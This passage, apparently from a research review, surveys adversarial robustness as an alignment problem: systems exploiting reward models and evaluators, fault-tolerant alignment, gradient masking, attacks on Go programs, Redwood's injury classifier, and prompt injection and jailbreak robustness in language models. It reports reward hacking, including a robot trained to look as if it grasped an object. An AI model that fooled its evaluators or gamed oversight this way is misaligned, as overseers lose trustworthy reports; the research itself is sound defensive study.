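and the chosen plan has an expected true value of only about 2.7. The rest of its score is luck. Still, 2.7 is much better than a random plan, which is worth 0 on average, and searching harder keeps helping. With a million plans, the expected true value rises to about 3.4.

Searching through more plans no longer helps when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, the top score among 10,000 plans is typically around 4,600. Almost all of that score is error, and the chosen plan is hardly better on average than one picked at random. The result can be even worse if the errors aren't independent of value, for example because harmful plans are the most likely to mislead the evaluator. An optimiser that can follow the evaluator's gradient can also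 seek out large errors instead of relying on chance, just as an attacker on an image classifier does far better than random noise.

High accuracy on ordinary inputs gives little protection against adversarial examples. Davis describes an experiment in which Gilmer and others trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no mistakes on 10 million test points. But the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions and cut through the spheres, so it would still misclassify some points on them.

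How dangerous this is depends on whether training can remove the extreme errors. In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and doubted that more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that classifying every small variation of an image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work. Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano's view, citing Gaziv and colleagues, who found that changes made with adversarially trained networks also alter what people see. If the same change fools both people and a network, the network's representation of a bird may be close to ours.

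A reply posted under Davis's essay objected that adversarial training treats only the symptoms, by teaching a model to give less weight to particular features. Adversarial training also needs a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct label for every altered input. With images, researchers can assume that a picture very close to a labelled cat still shows a cat. Plans have no such rule, because changing one step can turn a good plan into a disaster, and there is no obvious limit on what a superintelligent planner might propose. Asking people to judge every unusual plan would be slow, and they might be fooled too. The objection makes the image results less reassuring, though it doesn't show that evaluators must remain weak.

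Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, examine what this would mean for particular alignment methods. Most methods use "helper" models to train or check a main system. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which outputs people prefer. The main system is then trained to raise the predicted rating, which it can do by fooling the reward model. This can happen without the main system intending it, because training reinforces whatever outputs get a high predicted rating. Reward models used to train language models do give high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the main system for straying too far from the original model.

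The table shows how Gleave and McLean rated the risk for several methods. The ratings are their own subjective judgements.

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as judging debates between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
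| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which an imitative model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings depend more on incentive than on ability. A model that consults copies of itself has a lot of information about their weaknesses but doesn't benefit from sending them queries that make them fail.

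The best reply is that safety doesn't require a perfect evaluator, and Gleave and McLean accept much of this argument. In their example, a self-driving car's reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. Someone with the right stickers could waste the passengers' time but not kill them. People who keep retraining an evaluator can also fix an exploit if they notice it soon enough. Gleave and McLean therefore consider robustness solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. In March 2023 they gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it never would be.

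### Agents that don't look for their own weak spots

Shard theory describes values as many learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Its proponents reject the comparison between an agent's values and a classifier under attack. They argue that, unlike an attacker, who searches for inputs that fool the classifier, an agent has no reason to search for situations that would fool its own values.

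Shard theorists agree that no evaluator is likely to withstand a determined search by a very capable system, and conclude that developers should avoid building systems that care only about an evaluator's scores. Such a system would look for false reports that the evaluator would mistake for correct ones. A system that cared about writing correct reports would not go looking for false reports that could fool it, much as a person who wants to save money, and knows they can't resist a good salesman, can stay out of the showroom.

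On this view, values can be imperfect without being dangerous. Almost anyone might act badly under enough pain or exhaustion, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. The danger depends on whether an agent steers towards such situations or away from them. For example, users try to jailbreak chatbots, but chatbots don't steer ordinary conversations towards their own jailbreaks. Shard theorists also think computer security is a misleading model for instilling values, because a defence that blocks 99% of attacks soon fails once attackers adapt to it, whereas the training algorithm isn't an adversary.

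Critics reply that the conflict remains. If the system's idea of a correct report differs slightly from its developers', it may produce something that fully satisfies its own standard but that the developers would call an exploit, all without fooling itself. An agent also has to foresee which lines of thought would mislead it, and the hardest to recognise are the most dangerous.

The argument also assumes an agent that already has roughly the right values, which developers still have to produce. If they use a learned reward model, training itself searches for outputs that the model scores highly, whatever the finished system wants. Those can include outputs that the model scores highly by mistake. Shard theory therefore gives a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will look for flaws in its own values. It is less reassuring about training or about outsiders who attack the finished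 system. Researchers can now test whether training against a grader teaches a system to care about the grader.

### Designing for models that stay exploitable

Gleave and McLean see more promise in limiting the damage from exploits than in trying to prevent them all, an approach they call fault-tolerant alignment. They compare it to computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also restrict what each program may do, so that a remaining bug causes less harm. They favoured this approach partly because few people were working on it, while a decade of robustness research had brought only modest progress.

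One measure is to keep the main system and its evaluators apart. If a tool only checks the finished system, the main system should have no way to query it, and developers should not train on its results. This is hard to sustain in practice, because a company is unlikely to discard an expensive model over one failed check and will probably adjust the training and try again. Each new attempt gives the model another chance to pass by fooling the check instead of improving.

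Developers can also use several evaluators and treat an objection from any of them as a warning. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so similar reward models might all make the same mistake. A behavioural test combined with an inspection of the system's internals would be harder to fool, because an exploit would have to defeat two different methods.

Developers can also search less, by sampling a limited number of answers from a model that imitates people and choosing the one the evaluator prefers. For example, suppose that one in 1,000 of the normally distributed plans described earlier exploits a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. A search of 10,000 plans will include about ten exploits, and the evaluator will almost certainly choose one of them, with an expected true value of about 1.1. A search of 100 plans has only about a 10% chance of including an exploit, and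 the expected true value of the chosen plan is about 1.6, even counting the cases where the evaluator chooses an exploit.

Gleave and McLean also suggest periodically returning the main system to an earlier version and continuing its training with the latest evaluator. A new exploit can then fool the evaluator at first, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working. If the system develops differently under the old and new evaluators, the difference may reveal an exploit.

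These measures have drawbacks. Limiting the search limits how far the system can improve, and pure imitation stops at about human ability, so competing developers have a reason to optimize further. Fault tolerance also offers less protection against outsiders. If a well-intentioned AI system remained open to manipulation, hostile states or other AI systems could still turn it against the people it serves. Some part of the system still has to be trustworthy, although securing a small component should be easier than securing everything.

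### What the disagreements depend on

Much of the dispute is about whether the weakness shrinks as models become more capable and their training improves. Gleave and McLean propose measuring how quickly robustness and ordinary performance each improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen and the case for fault tolerance will strengthen. If robustness catches up, Christiano's expectation is more likely to be right, but the timing still matters, because an evaluator has to be robust while developers are using it to train a more powerful system.

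The danger also depends on how hard, if at all, something searches for inputs that the evaluator misjudges. A reward model that guides every training step is under constant pressure from this search, while an evaluator used only once, at the end of training, is under little. Shard theorists and their critics could agree on this and still disagree about what a trained system will search for once it can make its own plans.

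Robustness research usually treats human judgement as the correct answer, but it may not be a sound standard. Small changes to images can sway people too, and the reply to Davis suggested that human values may also have adversarial examples. If so, an AI system that sincerely tried to find out what people want could end up searching for those examples. It might offer entertainment that people can't resist, or moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. People can check their first reactions by thinking slowly and talking to others, but cults show that these checks sometimes fail even against human manipulators.

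Training has already produced systems that fool human judges. Gleave and McLean mention one that learned to look as if it were grasping an object without doing so. An evaluator that perfectly matched those judges would have made the same mistake. Catching the mistake requires evidence that doesn't depend on how things look to the judges, such as a sensor that measures whether the object has moved.

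## Whether training and scale remove the weakness

Christiano expected that large enough networks would become robust with enough adversarial training, while Yudkowsky expected exploitable flaws to remain. Researchers have since studied versions of this question in image classifiers, Go programs and language models. Adversarial training helped in each case, but mostly against attacks similar to those used in training.

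### Defences that hid the gradient

In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, which cut its error rate on such examples at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left error rates of 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network also made slightly fewer mistakes on normal digits. But when an adversarial example fooled it, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

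The 17.9% figure covers only one attack, FGSM, which tries a single altered copy of each image, chosen from the slope of the loss at the original. A network can learn to classify that copy correctly without becoming robust. Suppose the loss is low to the left of an image and high to the right, so FGSM steps right. Training could lower the loss on the right, as intended, or it could put a small dip in the loss just to the right of the image, so that the loss at the image now rises to the left. FGSM would then step left and miss the high loss that remains on the right. PGD can still reach it, because it starts from random points and takes many steps.

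Researchers call this gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues encountered it by accident in 2013, when the scores of neural networks changed too little to guide their attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed security against white-box attackers, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on hiding the gradient, and the researchers found ways around each form of hiding. For example, if a defence adds random noise to every image, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

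In 2024 Stanislav Fort, then at Google DeepMind, argued that robust vision is a small version of the alignment problem. In both cases people use examples to teach a machine something they can do but can't write down, such as recognising a tortoise or judging what is good. The machine's answers then match theirs almost everywhere, even on very noisy images. Yet mismatches are easy to find by searching for them, and a test on a fixed set of images would never reveal this. Fort thought adversarial training was a poor remedy because it fixes mistakes one by one and there are far too many possible images. He saw little hope of solving the broader problem if researchers couldn't solve this narrow one, which has clear benchmarks.

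Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence inspired by human eye movements. Their classifier took in several copies of each image at once, at different resolutions and with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's middle layers still respond as they would to a dog. They therefore took predictions from several layers and combined them with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one overconfident layer from dominating the result. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 without adversarial training, and about 78% with a small amount of it, which would have been a record. Attacks on the classifier produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which they took as a sign of real robustness.

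In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used the defense's public code to retrain the version without adversarial training, then attacked it on 100 test images. In the table, each row after the first PGD attack adds a technique to the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 61.8% |
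| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax, then transfer the result | 32.6% |
| Average the gradient over the random changes | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

CrossMax and the randomness had masked the gradient. None of these techniques was new. Some of the successful changes still looked like the target class, so such a resemblance does not prove that a model is robust. Fort found a bug in the team's first report that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The team did not test the version with adversarial training.

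Fort's argument doesn't depend on his defence, and the defence's failure somewhat supports the argument. The classifier did well on a standard set of attacks but failed once people looked for its particular weakness. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both re-evaluations, presented his field to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere".

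### How far adversarial training has come on images

That verdict understates how well adversarial training works. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under the PGD attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 later networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard with entries up to 2024. The best classifies 75.28% correctly under AutoAttack, a harder test, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. On unaltered images, its accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

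An attacker can therefore still fool the best robust network on about one in five of the images it normally gets right. If attacks always fool the ordinary model and every error is equally serious, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. Most robust networks offer a worse trade-off, with the 98 networks averaging 53.4% robust accuracy and 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

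Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much more scale could achieve. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted the loss under attack with a formula. For perfect synthetic data it reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow, but E remains. The fitted formula helped them train a network with 74% robust accuracy, then a record. It also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their record network had taken a little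 over 10²¹. An extrapolation over that distance is only a rough guide, and better training methods would change the constants, but it makes brute force look hopeless.

Ambiguous images partly explain the 90% ceiling. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like the labeled object. A change of 8/255 can make a tiny picture of a horse ambiguous. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that attacks of this size mostly alter features that separately trained networks share. The 75% should therefore be compared with about 90%, which leaves a gap of some 15 points on a simple task after more than a decade of work.

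### Superhuman players with blind spots

Image classifiers may be fragile because they aren't good enough at seeing. Researchers can test this idea with game-playing programs, since some of them play far better than any person.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack using simulated robots, including a game in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers kept it fixed and trained a new blocker, which could affect what the runner observed only by moving its own body. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost 86% of games against it, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the new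 blocker but did worse against normal ones. Training the runner against the new blocker protected it from that blocker, but repeating the attack produced another one that worked.

These robots were less capable than people, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary by playing it against successively stronger frozen versions of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary found a deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded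 the ring, and KataGo let it be captured.

This cyclic attack won over 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

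Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained the program more thoroughly, over nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the convolutional design made KataGo judge large groups too locally. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

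| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps per move, and winning at 65,536 steps took a different adversary. The program also reliably beat the attacks it had trained on. But most of the successful new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, with a differently shaped ring or a different group inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, so the program had apparently learned to recognise particular examples but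 not the general idea.

Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because legal moves are limited, the rules clearly determine the winner, and playing well need not conflict with playing robustly. Yet KataGo's very high average skill did not make it reliable in the worst case. Its search did not make up for the flaw, because the search relies on the network's own estimates of who is winning. A planner with a flawed evaluator has a similar problem, except that an opponent had to lead KataGo to the flaw. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust after training on enough varied attacks. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

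### Training away rare catastrophes

Alignment researchers became interested in adversarial training because some errors are unacceptable even once. A system that fails once in a million actions would pass almost any ordinary test, but it would fail about ten times a day if it took ten million actions daily. If people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one, developers can search for inputs that cause one and train the system on those inputs before releasing it.

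Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a deliberately simple task. As Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe it, a language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and an injury to any character counted as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that a sentence described an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one scored below a very strict threshold. The team then attacked the classifier in three ways:

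1. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages meant to get an injury past it.
2. Another language model paraphrased these into 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote 4,904 passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on the results. The time contractors needed to find a new failure then roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The quality of the stories did not noticeably decline.

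On ordinary stories, however, the strict threshold accounted for nearly all of the reduction in injurious sentences, cutting their share from 2.4% to about 0.003% before any adversarial training. The share was about 0.002% afterwards. Each estimate rests on two missed injuries in the test set. A count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so the test could easily have missed a large improvement, or there may have been none.

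In September 2022 the team published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which said that their original announcement had been too positive. They had hoped for a system that never failed as far as they could tell. But after about 40 minutes with the tool, one of them had written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let it through.

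Redwood Research had several explanations. Contractors had mostly found borderline cases, so the classifier had seldom trained on blatant ones. The team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. They also suspected that the classifier had learned to spot signs of their attacks instead of learning more about injuries, much as the Go programs had learned particular rings. A small model can also miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence. The team would rather have studied failures that only a capable model can cause and that it could choose to avoid. They concluded that robustness will not come easily, but that a better-run project might achieve it.

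### Language models: size and training

Crafted inputs still get past the safeguards of language models. Trends in robustness matter more than any single successful attack, because they indicate whether the problem is likely to shrink. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured these trends in models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. The attacker could add a short piece of text to each input.

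Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size. Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process.

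Howe and colleagues then compared the compute used for attack and defence. Suppose a defender uses k times as much compute for adversarial training, and an attacker then needs kˢ times as much to keep the same success rate. The defender gains an advantage only if s is above 1. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker could offset a hundredfold increase in the defender's compute with a tenfold increase. In all the models they studied, s was below 1, so attackers had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew, and if that continued, it could eventually pass to defenders of very large models. This is the most direct support for Christiano's expectation, but it extrapolates beyond the models tested.

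Evaluators do not yet show a trend of becoming harder to fool as they get larger. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, none of them adversarially trained as far as the researchers knew. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the hardest to fool, and an attack that inserts sentences worked better on larger models. In contrast, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that, across 21 language models, those with larger capacity were generally more resistant to prompts in which some of the worked examples had wrong labels, provided the model could do the task at all. But flipping labels is a much weaker test than searching for wording that fools a particular model.

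### Language models: reasoning time

Giving a model more time to reason before it answers may also defend against attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on two of OpenAI's o1 models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), with no adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. With more reasoning, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. Making models larger had brought little or no such benefit on its own. Reasoning also improves a model's performance on ordinary tasks, which adversarial training often reduces.

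More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were unclear. Attackers could often rephrase a harmful request so that answering it did not clearly break the policy. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply the law more carefully but not to close its loopholes.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when attackers could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Each additional step gives a model another chance to reveal something forbidden. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63%.

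Reasoning also seems to complement adversarial training more than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning time helps most when a model is already robust. Its proposed explanation is that a model can reach a safe answer by reasoning only if the attacked input still resembles its training data.

Newer models still have part of the weakness. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models with attacks over several turns of conversation. Most were much more resistant than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and conformity accounted for half of the failures. Some newer designs reason in internal numbers instead of words, and *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that eight such models were also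 consistently vulnerable.
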